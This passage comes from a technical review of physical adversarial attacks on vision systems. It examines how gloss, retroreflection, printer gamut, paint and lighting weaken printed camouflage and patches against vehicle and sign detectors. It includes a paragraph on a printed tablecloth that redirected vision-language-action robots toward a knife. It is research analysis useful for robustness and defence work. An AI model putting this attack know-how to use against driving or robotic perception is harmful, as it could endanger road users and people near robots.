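| 45° | 5% | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 60° | 9% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 75° | 25% | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 85° | 61% | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The table uses a mirrored sky of 8,000 cd/m² at every angle. In practice, a panel mirrors a different part of its surroundings at each angle, and one that mirrors dark asphalt would do better than these figures.

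Random image changes during optimisation cover only part of this range. *ACTIVE* multiplied image contrast by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.5 and shifted brightness by up to 0.25. If the camera adjusts its exposure so that the pale stripe keeps its value, the shaded reflection at 75° reduces the difference between the two stripes from 0.55 to 0.19 in stored sRGB values (on a scale of 0 to 1). This is about a third of the original difference, well below *ACTIVE*'s minimum contrast factor of 0.75. *ACTIVE*'s learned renderer can add further reflections, but only ones that occur in its reference images.

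An adversarial texture can still work after losing contrast. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (Shao, 2023) found that adversarial patches tolerate large changes in brightness, and that transferring colours or adding noise did little to weaken them. Unlike these changes, a reflection varies across the panel and moves with the camera, so the finding may not carry over, but it is still a good reason not to read 0.29 as a failed attack.

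### The mirror image of the sun

Where a smooth laminate mirrors the sun, no choice of ink could make the printed pattern visible. The sun's disc covers only about 0.00007 steradians of the sky, so to deliver 80,000 lux it must have a luminance of around 1.2 billion cd/m². Even head-on, the laminate reflects 4% of that, or about 47 million cd/m², which is some 3,000 times the brightness of the pale stripe. Within the sun's reflection, the two stripes therefore differ by 0.03%.

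On a flat, smooth panel this highlight is half a degree wide, or about 9 cm across on a car 10 metres away. It is smaller on a curved panel. The highlight slides over the body as the car or camera moves, so it hides a different part of the texture in each frame. Clipping and lens flare in the camera can enlarge the hidden area, but any equally bright source would cause them.

A rougher surface spreads the highlight, so the pattern loses some of its contrast over a wide area rather than all of it in a small one. At a roughness of 0.4, with 4% head-on reflection and the same 80,000 lux, the microfacet formula gives a luminance of about 10,000 cd/m² at the centre of the highlight, where the stripes have a contrast of 0.38. At a roughness of 0.8, the highlight peaks at about 600 cd/m² and the contrast stays near 0.79. In direct sun, a slightly matte wrap could therefore be worse for the attacker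 than a glossy one if the wide highlight covers most of the pattern, while a very matte wrap should be better than either.

### What changed when camouflage moved into Unreal

The best-known evidence on gloss comes from *ACTIVE*, which used the YOLOv3 detector to score four camouflages, first in each method's own renderer and then in a full Unreal Engine 4 render. A plain car scored an AP@0.5 of 99.57% in Unreal. A rise from the first score to the second means the attack got weaker.

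| Camouflage | Own renderer | Unreal Engine 4 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88.55 | 96.09 | 7.5 |
| FCA | 52.05 | 92.28 | 40.2 |
| DTA | 16.91 | 41.95 | 25.0 |
| ACTIVE | 1.28 | 7.29 | 6.0 |

*ACTIVE* reports that light reflections, which the mesh renderer leaves out, mostly obscured the DAS and FCA textures, and suggests that the car's metallic material was responsible. This explanation is reasonable, and FCA's score of 92 in Unreal is what one would expect if reflections hid most of the texture from the detector.

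The test can't establish it, though, because the move to Unreal changed several things at once. DTA's renderer already approximates Unreal's reflections, yet DTA still lost 25 points, which *ACTIVE* attributes to inaccurate texture mapping. If mapping errors can cause a drop that large with gloss largely accounted for, it's unclear how much of FCA's 40-point drop came from gloss.

FCA also had its own mapping problem, because the test car was the Audi e-tron with its mirrored unwrap. *ACTIVE*'s appendix describes the transfer as a full render at Unreal's "epic" quality but doesn't explain how the team matched the unwrap. The textures also differed in coverage and origin, since DAS covers only part of the car, and the team took the DAS and FCA textures from their published code but optimised the DTA texture again.

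A second test in the same paper suggests that the gloss explanation is incomplete. Over a wider range of camera positions, YOLOv3 scored 91% on the plain car, 89% on DAS, 77% on FCA and 70% on a car covered in a random pattern. If reflections hide textures on this car, they should hide the random pattern too, yet it lowered the score more than FCA did. The explanation could still hold if the random pattern had stronger contrasts and so stayed more visible, or if the team applied it to a less glossy material, but the published scores are not enough to determine which is right.

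Paper prints on toy cars give a rough cross-check, since they are probably duller than CARLA's paint. In FCA's own toy test, Faster R-CNN's correct detections fell to 24%. In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) printed FCA again on an HP colour printer and stuck it to a 1:24 Audi. The same type of detector scored an AP@0.5 of 0.874, against 0.995 for the bare toy. The two tests use different measures, but their results are much too far apart for that to matter much. FCA can evidently fail on a printed toy as well, and gloss is not an obvious cause there.

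A controlled test would take fairly little work. It would render the car in Unreal with the specular value at its default and again at zero, keeping FCA's texture, unwrap, camera and lighting fixed. Repeating this with a random pattern and a plain colour would show whether gloss weakens the optimised pattern in particular. A limited search found no such test on a camouflaged vehicle, simulated or real, and no comparison of matte and gloss prints of the same adversarial texture.

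Li and colleagues used Phong shading, an older model in which lamps produce highlights of adjustable strength, and drew the material's reflectivity at random between 0.5 and 1.5 during optimisation. Basic Phong shading doesn't mirror the sky or make surfaces more reflective at shallow viewing angles (the Fresnel effect). Their experiment on "reflection coefficients" varied only light intensity, over a tenfold range. The attack success rate was 97.9% at the dimmest setting and 96.9% at the brightest. Brightness alone doesn't change a diffuse pattern's contrast, so the near-constant success rate isn't evidence that the attack can withstand gloss.

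### Signs at night, screens in the sun

The microfacet formula does not include retroreflection, which occurs on road signs. Retroreflective sheeting contains glass beads or prisms that send light back towards its source over a wide range of incoming angles. A car's headlamps sit close to its camera, so the camera receives much of the returning light. The lowest grade of white sign sheeting in common use returns about 70 cd/m² for each lux of headlamp light, while a perfectly white diffuse surface returns 0.32.

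Retroreflection can rearrange an adversarial pattern instead of merely fading it. Transparent ink on the sheeting tints the light on its way in and out, so it keeps its colour at night. An opaque sticker blocks the beads, so a pale one that is nearly as bright as the sign by day can look black next to it in headlamps. A simulator with only diffuse and microfacet materials would render the pattern incorrectly at night, and adjusting the roughness wouldn't fix it.

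Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested adversarial speed-limit signs in sun, under cloud and at night. They had the signs made to production specifications, including the material. The material would normally be retroreflective sheeting, although they don't name the grade. They filmed the signs with two phones and ran YOLOv5 on more than 200 frames for each combination of distance and angle.

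At night, results varied widely by type of attack:

- The attack that aimed for any wrong label fell below 60% success at 15 to 20 metres, seen from within 30° of the front. Jia and colleagues say that strong reflection from direct lighting covered the pattern.
- The attack that aimed to hide the sign fell below 70% at 10 to 15 metres for some angles.
- The attack that made a meaningless pattern read as a 5 km/h limit had its best results at night, especially at 10 to 20 metres, but did very poorly within 10 metres.
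- The attack that turned a 40 limit into a 60 almost failed within 10 metres at night and did well between 10 and 20.

All four came close to 100% at some distance and angle in the dark. Reflection probably explains part of the unevenness, since the amount of light returned depends strongly on distance and angle. But night also changes exposure and noise, and the study did not test non-reflective copies of the signs for comparison, so the 60% figure cannot be attributed to retroreflection alone.

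Reflections are a bigger problem on screens. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, fixed flat televisions to a car and switched between patches as the camera moved around it. Their best patches kept YOLOv2 from labelling the car correctly in 80% of frames in an underground car park. Outdoors at noon on a sunny day, the best result was 23.2%, even though the team had randomised brightness, contrast and noise during optimisation, partly to prepare for reflections.

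This result doesn't carry over to vinyl, because a print gets brighter with the daylight while a screen's output is fixed. Suppose a television shows white at 300 cd/m², a common figure, and displays the two stripes at 15 and 180. A head-on reflection of the 8,000 cd/m² sky adds 320 to each, and the contrast drops to 0.20. The same reflection leaves a sunlit print's contrast at 0.81. Hoory and colleagues attribute the failure to both the brighter surroundings and the sunlight reflected from the screens, and their test doesn't separate the two.

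*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 frames from an iPhone 16 Pro. A printed patch became less effective as the light increased over five levels. A purely diffuse print should have kept its contrast, so brightness alone probably doesn't explain the decline. Overexposure or reflection off the printed paper may have contributed.

### Whether glare helps the attacker anyway

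Someone arguing that these attacks work could reply that the pattern doesn't have to survive the gloss, because the attacker also succeeds if glare alone confuses the detector.

Reflected light can cause errors. *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used a mirror to reflect sunlight or torchlight onto objects, with a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out to colour and shape the light. In digital tests, such reflections fooled image and traffic-sign classifiers more than 99% of the time, and physical trials with sunlight and a torch also succeeded. However, a search algorithm chose each reflection's position, shape, colour and transparency, whereas sunlight falls on a bonnet by chance. The attack also targeted classifiers, which don't have to locate a car in a street.

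For vehicle detectors, the available results suggest the opposite. The plain car in *ACTIVE*'s first comparison had the metallic material that supposedly hid the camouflage, and YOLOv3 still scored 99.57. This is unsurprising, since detectors learn from photographs full of shiny cars. In the screen experiment, strong sun on the televisions made the detector find the car more often. Glare that washes out an adversarial texture may therefore leave a car the detector can easily recognize, unless the glare covers enough of the car to hide its shape.

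## Colours a printer or paint can reproduce

A printer can only reproduce colours within its gamut, so even a matte, glare-free print can present a detector with a different pattern from the one designed. Unreal doesn't have this limit, so a simulated car can be a shade of green that no wrap shop could print.

### Why a screen colour may not print

A screen makes green by lighting its green elements and leaving the red and blue ones dark. A print starts with white material, and each ink removes part of the reflected light. Cyan ink absorbs mainly red, magenta mainly green, and yellow mainly blue. To print pure green, a printer lays solid cyan over solid yellow.

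Real inks also absorb some of the light they should reflect. Suppose the cyan ink reflects 10% of red light, 55% of green and 80% of blue, and the yellow ink reflects 85%, 80% and 8%. One layer over the other reflects roughly the product, which is 8.5%, 44% and 6%. The file specified the sRGB values (0, 255, 0), but the print comes out near (82, 177, 72), a much duller green. Some solid cyan inks lie outside the range of an ordinary screen. But screens cover a much wider range overall, as Lim (2022) points out in *Our Printer Photo Tests*.

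Printers make intermediate colours from dots too small to see. *Convex Dynamics and Applications* lists eight colours that a dot can have: cyan, magenta, yellow, their overprints red, green and blue, black, and the white of the paper. From a distance, the eye or camera averages these colours in proportion to the area each covers. An average always lies between the colours being averaged, so the printable colours, or gamut, form a solid shape with those eight colours at its corners. A print can't be brighter than the bare material or darker than the blackest ink.

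The corner colours alone aren't enough to work out which ink amounts a printer should use. *Implementation Note 2* (2026) gives the textbook conversion from RGB, which sets black to *K* = 1 − max(*R*, *G*, *B*) and cyan to *C* = (1 − *R* − *K*)/(1 − *K*). It explains that this conversion fails on a real printer because dots spread as they soak into the paper, and because the colour of an overprint depends on the order of the inks and on how well the second sticks to the first. *Digital Color Imaging* describes a similar problem with models that average the corner colours by area, since the relation between the control values sent to the printer and the area the ink covers is usually unknown in advance.

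Print shops therefore print a chart of known ink amounts (one standard chart has 1,617 patches), measure the resulting colours, and search numerically for the ink amounts that come closest to each requested colour. They save the result in a device profile, which colour-management software uses to convert files for that printer and material.

When a colour is outside the gamut, the software replaces it according to a setting called the rendering intent. Relative colorimetric intent leaves printable colours nearly unchanged and moves the others to the boundary of the gamut. Two different greens in an adversarial texture can then become the same printable green, which removes the edge between them. Perceptual intent compresses the whole range of colours, which tends to keep such edges but weakens contrast everywhere. Printing the same file on the same machine with different intents can therefore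 produce different physical attacks.

Gamut mapping methods were designed to look good to people. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Color Gamut Mapping Algorithms* (Dugay, Farup and Hardeberg, 2008), 20 observers judged five of these methods on 20 images. No method was best overall, although one was clearly inaccurate, and the results varied greatly from image to image. A method that preserves the look of a photograph may not preserve what a detector responds to in an adversarial texture.

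### How far apart two colours are

The usual measure of a printing error is the CIEDE2000 colour difference, or ΔE00. It starts from the CIELAB colour space, which describes a colour by its lightness *L\**, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and two coordinates, *a\** (green to red) and *b\** (blue to yellow). Chroma, the vividness of a colour, is its distance from grey:

$$C^* = \sqrt{(a^*)^2 + (b^*)^2}$$

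After a small correction to *a\**, ΔE00 combines the differences in lightness, chroma and hue:

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

The factors *S* shrink the differences that people find hard to see, such as a difference in chroma between two vivid colours. The last term corrects for an irregularity among blues. A ΔE00 of about 1 is barely visible.

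Equal distances in RGB can correspond to very different values of ΔE00. On the 0–255 scale, adding 40 levels of blue to a pure green gives a ΔE00 of only about 1, while adding the same amount to a mid-grey gives about 16. ΔE00 is a better guide than RGB distance to whether a print shop would accept a colour match, but not necessarily to whether an attack survives, because ΔE00 is designed to match human perception and a detector's input is RGB.

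### The non-printability score

Most attack papers that deal with printing at all use the non-printability score (NPS), which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) for eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. Given a set *P* of printable colours, the score of one pixel *x* is the product of its distances from all of them, and the score of the pattern is the sum over its pixels:

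$$\text{NPS}(x) = \prod_{c \in P} |x - c|$$

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used a simpler form, in which only the nearest printable colour counts:

$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{x \in \text{patch}} \min_{c \in P} |x - c|$$

A bright red pixel might have the values (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) on a scale from 0 to 1, and a palette might contain three printable colours: dark grey (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), brick red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2) and off-white (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The pixel's distances from these colours are 0.80, 0.24 and 1.13, respectively. The product of the distances is 0.22 and the minimum is 0.24.

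Both scores are zero when the pixel matches a colour in the palette, but they differ otherwise. If the palette gains a navy blue at distance 0.89, the product drops to 0.20 even though the red is no easier to print, while the minimum stays at 0.24. With 30 colours at a typical distance of 0.6, the product is about 0.0000002, so its weight in the optimisation depends heavily on the size of the palette. The minimum avoids this problem because it uses only the nearest colour.

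The formula also treats a gamut as a list of isolated colours, when a printer can produce every colour between them. Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is among the easiest colours to print, because black dots on white paper produce it. But its nearest colour in the same palette is the brick red, at a distance of 0.47, so the grey scores almost twice as badly as the bright red.

NPS is also only one term in a weighted sum, so optimisation can still produce an unprintable colour if that colour helps the attack enough. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave NPS a weight of 0.01.

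Researchers choose the palette themselves, so it may not match their printer. Thys and colleagues describe the set as the colours of "a common printer" and do not link it to the printer, film or lighting used in a particular attack. Shrestha and colleagues criticise the use of a fixed reference palette. That criticism does not apply to Tan and colleagues, who followed the procedure of Sharif and colleagues. They printed a chart covering a fifth of the RGB colours on their own T-shirt printer, photographed it with a phone, and reduced the result to 30 colours. Their palette reflects that printer, but it also includes the phone's colour errors and the effect of the room's lighting.

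Tan and colleagues then compared the hue histograms of three patches before and after printing. The similarity was between 0.82 and 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match, and they credit NPS with greatly reducing colour loss. But they optimised all three patches with NPS, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. Hue histograms also don't measure lightness, chroma or each colour's position in the pattern. Thys and colleagues filmed a printed patch that hid people well, but they didn't print one optimised without the penalty either.

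### Two roof decals that differ only in ink

Shrestha and colleagues measured the printable palette instead of assuming one. They printed a chart of 216 colours with the printer and material they intended to use, scanned it, and compared each scanned colour with the one requested. The median ΔE00 was 14.4, the same as the difference between two mid-greys with sRGB values of 101 and 137, and one colour in twenty was off by 24.9 or more. Mean chroma fell from 60.1 to 32.7, so the printable palette was about 46% less vivid than the optimiser would otherwise have assumed.

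They reduced the chart to eight colours and put those into the optimisation. One term of the loss replaces the hard minimum of NPS with a soft one, measured in ΔE00:

$$L_{\text{ink}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\beta \log \sum_k e^{-\Delta E_{00}(x,\,c_k)/\beta}\right] \Big/ \Delta_{\text{ref}}$$

A hard minimum pulls a pixel only towards its nearest ink. With β at 0.25, a pixel roughly midway between two inks is pulled towards both. A separate step then maps the pattern's colours to the palette, so the optimiser can't sacrifice printability for other objectives, as it can with NPS.

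The main experiment compared two decals, each 2 metres square. The team optimised both with the same 17 recorded settings, including the models under attack, the number of steps and the starting design. One decal drew its colours from an evenly spaced RGB cube and the other from the measured set. The median distance from a decal's colours to the nearest printable colour was 8.0 for the cube decal and zero for the other. The team optimised each decal three times from different random seeds and tested it on 2,534 simulated views of a box truck and two pickups, none of which had been used in training.

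Most of the attacked models were segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image. An attack on one of them succeeds if the overlap between the region labelled as a vehicle and the real vehicle drops below 50%. CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes the object's name as text, ran with three prompts, so the 11 models gave 13 conditions. With one of those prompts, CLIPSeg never found the vehicle even without a decal, so that condition has no success rate. The control was the unoptimised starting design, an ordinary-looking cargo marking, at the same size.

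The table gives mean attack success rates over the three seeds. "Clear" means the three results for one ink set don't overlap with the three for the other.

| Model | Type | Control | Cube colours | Measured colours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | segmentation | 0.173 | 0.655 | 0.775 | +0.120, clear |
| SegFormer-B0 | segmentation | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.147 | +0.041, clear |
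| SegFormer-B2 | segmentation | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | +0.005, clear |
| FCN-R50 | segmentation | 0.012 | 0.187 | 0.213 | +0.025, overlapping |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | segmentation | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 | +0.010, overlapping |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | segmentation | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.035 | −0.003, overlapping |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | text-prompted | 0.326 | 0.553 | 0.434 | −0.120, clear |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | text-prompted | 0.370 | 0.536 | 0.414 | −0.122, clear |
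| YOLOv8n | detector | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.044 | −0.018, clear |
| FCOS | detector | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.056 | −0.010, clear |
| Faster R-CNN | detector | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.027 | −0.007, marginal |
| RetinaNet | detector | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.051 | −0.002, overlapping |

Restricting a decal to printable colours therefore didn't reliably weaken it. The measured colours made the decal more effective against three segmentation models and less effective against CLIPSeg and two detectors. The largest gain, against DeepLabv3-R101, is less impressive than it looks because that model's success rates cover only the 27% of views in which it found the undecorated vehicle. With only three runs per ink set, even complete separation between the sets' results gives a p-value no lower than 0.10.

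Neither decal had much effect on object detectors, the usual target in driving research. After subtracting the control, the attack success rate rose by no more than 0.026 on any detector with either ink set. The control accounted for between about a third and nearly nine tenths of the raw success, depending on the detector and the ink set. Because the attacks were so weak, we can't use the detector rows to estimate how much effectiveness a strong detector attack would lose in printing.

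The comparison also leaves out the approach used in most camouflage papers, which is to optimise with unrestricted colours and let the printer change them afterwards. Shrestha and colleagues tested the effect of choosing from a smaller palette, but they report no score for the cube decal in the colours the printer would have given it. That test would need only the existing chart and simulator.

### Which property of the palette mattered

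The gains may have come about because dull, simple palettes suit aerial cameras, which blur fine detail. The team tested this with another series of decals against SegFormer-B0, changing only the palette. The measured palette scored 0.151 when rerun for this comparison.

- With eight colours throughout, halving the chroma lowered success to 0.103. Raising it by half gave 0.146, and doubling it gave 0.142, so extra vividness made no detectable difference.
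- With chroma held about constant, palettes of 3, 5, 16 and 32 colours scored 0.110, 0.119, 0.107 and 0.126. The number of colours showed no trend.
- Three palettes had the same number of colours, lightness and chroma as the measured one, but random hues. They scored 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136.

Results from repeated runs with one palette had a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the random hues changed the result far more than chance alone would. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the specific colours in a palette matter and that neither its vividness nor its size explains the advantage, but they leave the reason open.

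The advantage on this model may come from a lucky choice of eight colours. Sixteen colours from the same printer's chart scored 0.107, almost the same as the cube's average of 0.106, so another selection from the same gamut might have no advantage. This is a guess, because each palette had only one run, but it is a reason not to expect printable colours to help an attacker in general.

Besides using only the eight colours, the printable decal had to avoid fine detail and stay close to the cargo marking, and its optimisation simulated printing and lighting errors. One run of it reached 0.127 on SegFormer-B0, compared with 0.265 for a decal with unconstrained pixels. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference each restriction or the simulated errors caused.

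### The physical test

The team printed the measured-colour decal at small scale, put it on two die-cast vehicles, and photographed each with and without it. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 matched the range of altitudes in the simulation. The RetinaNet detector found the vehicle in all 21 pairs, both with and without the decal.

Zero successes in *n* independent trials put a 95% upper limit on the true success rate of

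$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 0.133 for 21 trials. The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was 0.121, so the physical result doesn't contradict the simulation. If 0.121 were the true rate, 21 trials would still produce no successes about 7% of the time.

The upper limit of 0.133 is probably too low. The 21 pairs came from seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position are likely to succeed or fail together. Counting seven independent trials instead of 21 would raise the limit to 0.35. The team excluded the only success, in which the detector's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356, because the camera was closer than any in the simulation.

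The test included neither a printed cube decal nor a printed control, so it adds nothing to the comparison of ink sets. The decal also sat on a pickup's cargo bed, although it had been optimised for a roof. The test is mainly useful as a warning about sample size, since the team estimates that distinguishing a rate of 0.121 from zero would take about a hundred pairs.

### Whether pixel differences predict a weaker attack

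*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 99.34% of pixels differ between a digital patch and a photograph of its print, even with an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. Ordinary camera noise accounts for most of this figure, because the count includes any pixel that changes by even one level. When an unchanged laboratory scene was photographed every 30 seconds, 78.26% of pixels differed from one photograph to the next. The largest change averaged 221 levels for printing and 75 for noise, so it distinguishes the two better than the pixel count does.

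Their attacks were much weaker in print. Average detector confidence across a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with the printed one. Besides the change in colour, the printed patch had real lighting, surface reflection, camera noise and slightly different placement, so it is unclear how much of the weakening came from the ink.

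Shao's digital experiments separate some of these effects. Shao changed patches in several ways and measured how often they still made an image classifier give the attacker's chosen label. The first column below is the span of brightness values in the patch, so the last row has the least contrast.

| Brightness span | Unchanged | Same shift everywhere | 10% random drift | 20% random drift | Slight blur |
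|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 89.4% | 90.8% | 87.6% | 83.3% | 47.8% |
| 0.35 | 89.5% | 87.9% | 84.2% | 67.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.24 | 74.2% | 75.3% | 68.6% | 27.3% | 10.1% |

A constant colour shift changes every pixel but barely reduces a patch's success, because it preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels. Random drift alters those differences. The full-contrast patch remains effective at 20% drift, but the low-contrast patch loses almost two thirds of its success. Shao's summary that patches resist colour changes is true only of high-contrast patches. Blur reduces success the most in every row, even though it leaves the average colour unchanged.

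The number of changed pixels is therefore a poor predictor of attack loss. A better predictor would probably be the size of the printing error relative to the colour steps the attack relies on. A narrow gamut can increase this ratio in two ways, by adding error and by shrinking the steps. Shao tested a constant colour shift and random drift, but a printer's errors match neither exactly, because they vary from colour to colour yet are nearly the same each time a given colour appears. Shao also attacked a classifier, and detectors may respond differently.

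Printing errors can weaken very faint attacks. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) changed six photographs by at most 4 levels per colour channel, which people can't see. A classifier labelled five of the six originals correctly but none of the changed versions. After the team printed the changed images on a colour laser printer and photographed them, the classifier labelled three correctly. Printing the originals didn't reduce the number it labelled correctly. The printing errors therefore left ordinary image content recognisable but were large enough to disrupt a 4-level attack. Vehicle camouflage uses far bolder patterns, so the same printer should weaken it less.

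### Predicting the printed colour

Because a printer's errors are mostly repeatable, an attacker can also account for them when optimising an image. At each step, Xu and colleagues printed the current images, photographed the sheet and computed the loss from the photograph. To compute the gradient, they treated printing as if it changed nothing, which gives roughly the right direction because a brighter pixel in the file is usually brighter in print. After 12 steps, with the same 4-level limit, the classifier misclassified all six printed images. The digital versions had become weaker attacks, and the classifier got three of them right. A digital score can therefore underrate an attack designed for print, as well as overrate one that ignores printing.

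Reprinting a car wrap at every optimisation step is impractical, so a model of the printer has to be used instead. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built one in *TRAP*. Their attack is a printed tablecloth that misleads robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They printed a board of reference colours, photographed it under real conditions, and trained a small network to predict the photographed colour from the digital one. The network has three inputs, three outputs and two hidden layers of 16 units, for a total of 387 adjustable values.

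The network runs inside the optimisation, so the optimiser works with approximately the colours that the robot's camera will record. The network's smooth mapping covers the whole RGB range, which solves the problem of isolated palette colours. If two vivid greens print alike, the network can learn to map them to the same output, and switching between them then does not improve the objective.

Huang and colleagues show pictures in which the colour-corrected patch looks closer to the photograph. In 50 physical trials, their two tablecloth designs redirected the robot to a knife 38% and 34% of the time. They report no trials without the colour correction, so how much it strengthens the attack is unknown.

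A driving simulator couldn't use such a network unchanged, because the photograph of the board combines the printer's errors with the camera's and with the colour of the room light. If a researcher fed the predicted colours to Unreal as albedo, the engine would add lighting to colours that already included it. The simulator needs the print's own albedo, separated from the effects of the light and the camera.

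### Colours that match only under one lamp

A scanner comes closer to measuring albedo, because its lamp is fixed and known. But even a perfect scan gives the albedo for that lamp. A camera channel adds up light over a band of wavelengths λ, so the albedo it records is a weighted average:

$$\rho = \frac{\int E(\lambda)\, s(\lambda)\, \rho(\lambda)\, d\lambda}{\int E(\lambda)\, s(\lambda)\, d\lambda}$$

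Here *E* is the spectrum of the light, *s* is the sensitivity of the channel and ρ(λ) is the fraction of light reflected at each wavelength. Two inks with different spectra can have equal averages under one lamp and unequal averages under another, which is called metamerism.

Suppose one ink reflects 30% across the whole red band, and another reflects 20% in one half of the band and 40% in the other. Under a scanner lamp that is equally strong in both halves, both inks have a measured reflectance of 30%. Under outdoor light that is twice as strong in the first half, the second ink's measured reflectance drops to 27% while the first ink's stays at 30%. An edge between the two inks would be invisible in the scan but faintly visible outdoors. For the same reason, an edge that was visible in the scan could fade outdoors.

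A simulator that stores three albedo values per point can't reproduce this, whatever the values. The effect is small for many pairs of inks, and probably smaller than a median error of 14.4. It matters more when a print has to match existing car paint, because ink and paint use different pigments. Some of the 14.4 may also come from the scanner, since Shrestha and colleagues describe straightening the scanned chart but not calibrating the scanner's colours.

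### Paint

A practical spray-painted design has perhaps three to six colours, because each one needs its own round of masking, spraying and drying. A printer mixes a few inks into thousands of colours on the surface, while a painter mixes each colour in advance. A single paint can be more vivid than any print, because the painter can choose a pigment for that one colour. Masking tape gives sharp edges, but freehand spraying gives soft ones several centimetres wide, which would remove fine detail much as Shao's blur did.

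The nearest-colour form of NPS does suit paint, because the available colours are a short list. It would be better still for the optimiser to assign each region one paint from that list, as Shrestha and colleagues did with their inks. In their tests, three colours scored 0.110 and 32 scored 0.126, a difference within the noise. A small palette may therefore weaken an attack only slightly, although the tests used simulated decals seen from the air. A limited search found no published test of an adversarial texture applied to a vehicle with sprayed or masked paint.

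A list of colours cannot fully describe metallic paint. Beneath the clear coat, thin aluminium flakes lie roughly parallel to the surface and act as tiny mirrors, so the paint looks bright when the camera is near the mirror direction of the light and much darker from other angles. Suppose a silver metallic stripe has an apparent albedo of 0.90 near the mirror direction and 0.20 away from it, next to a solid grey stripe of 0.40. The silver stripe is brighter in the first view and darker in the second, so the contrast reverses as the car drives past.

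A designer could avoid this by using only solid colours, or by covering metallic paint completely with opaque vinyl, since partly transparent film would let the flakes show through. In a simulator, a texture that replaces only the base colour of the stock paint may keep the paint's flakes and gloss, giving the camouflage a metallic sparkle that an ordinary printed wrap would lack.

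## Sunlight, shadows and time of day

A printed wrap has nearly the same albedo at midnight as at noon, but very different light falls on it. Papers on adversarial textures usually call every such difference "lighting". The word covers three kinds of change, and they affect a pattern differently:

- The level of the light can change by the same factor all over the car, as when a cloud covers the sun.
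- Its colour can change, so that red, green and blue light each rise or fall by a different factor, as at sunset or under a street lamp.
- The pattern of sun and shadow on the car can change, as when the shadow of a lamp post falls across one door.

As shown earlier, neither of the first two changes alters a purely diffuse texture's contrast within a colour channel. A camera's exposure also corrects most of the first change, and its white balance corrects part of the second. But an ordinary camera applies the same exposure and white balance to the whole frame, so it can't undo a shadow that covers half a door.

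### What random brightness changes imitate

Attackers usually prepare for changing light by randomly varying the brightness and contrast of the training images. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) is a fairly typical example. Its EOT multiplies colour, brightness and contrast by random factors between 0.75 and 1.25, and applies a random gamma curve that lightens or darkens the mid-tones.

All of these changes apply the same rule to every pixel. A brightness factor of 0.75 darkens the sunlit and shaded halves of a door alike, so it imitates only a change in the overall light level. A contrast factor moves all pixels towards or away from a single average, a bit like a change in haze. In common image libraries, a colour factor makes the image more or less vivid but doesn't tint it. If the colour factor here works the same way, the recipe leaves out the colour of the light as well as the pattern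 of sun and shade.

*AdvScene* doesn't vary the light, so it can't show whether lighting changes matter. Yuan and Zhang reconstruct real scenes from photographs, insert a patch, and render each scene from 2,457 camera settings that differ in angle, distance, zoom and framing. Each scene keeps the light from its original photographs, and they leave lighting changes and shadows to future work. Average attack success was similar for rendered patches (46.0%) and printed ones (45.3%), but this isn't evidence that they would match at other times of day. Yuan and Zhang also tested parts of EOT separately and found that geometric changes gave most of the benefit. They didn't test the brightness and colour changes alone, and those could hardly have helped in scenes with constant light.

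Zhou and colleagues varied the light in their tests. Adding random changes in scale, position, brightness and contrast lowered the average AP@0.5 across six detectors from 0.095 to 0.082. The gain is small, possibly because their training images already included several sun heights.

### One brightness and one contrast for each sign

Even a crude lighting correction can change a test result a lot. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a benchmark that pastes adversarial patches onto 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. Before pasting a patch, the program relights it:

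$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

*P* is a stored pixel value of the patch, from 0 to 1. The program estimates α and β from the pixel values of the sign underneath. It sets β to their 20th percentile and α to the difference between their 80th and 20th percentiles. A sign in deep shade therefore gets a dark patch with little contrast.

The formula has the same form as *aρ* + *b*, but it works on stored pixel values and uses one pair of numbers for all three colour channels. It can correct for the brightness of the light and for uniform reflection or haze, but it doesn't account for the colour of the light. A shadow edge would also cause errors. On a sign that is half in the sun, the bright and dark halves together widen the range of pixel values, so the program may give the patch extra contrast instead of a shadow edge.

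To check the method, the team photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch. The root-mean-square difference between the relit patch and the photographed one was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 of 255 levels. Fitting a polynomial to the colours, or matching their mean and spread, did no better.

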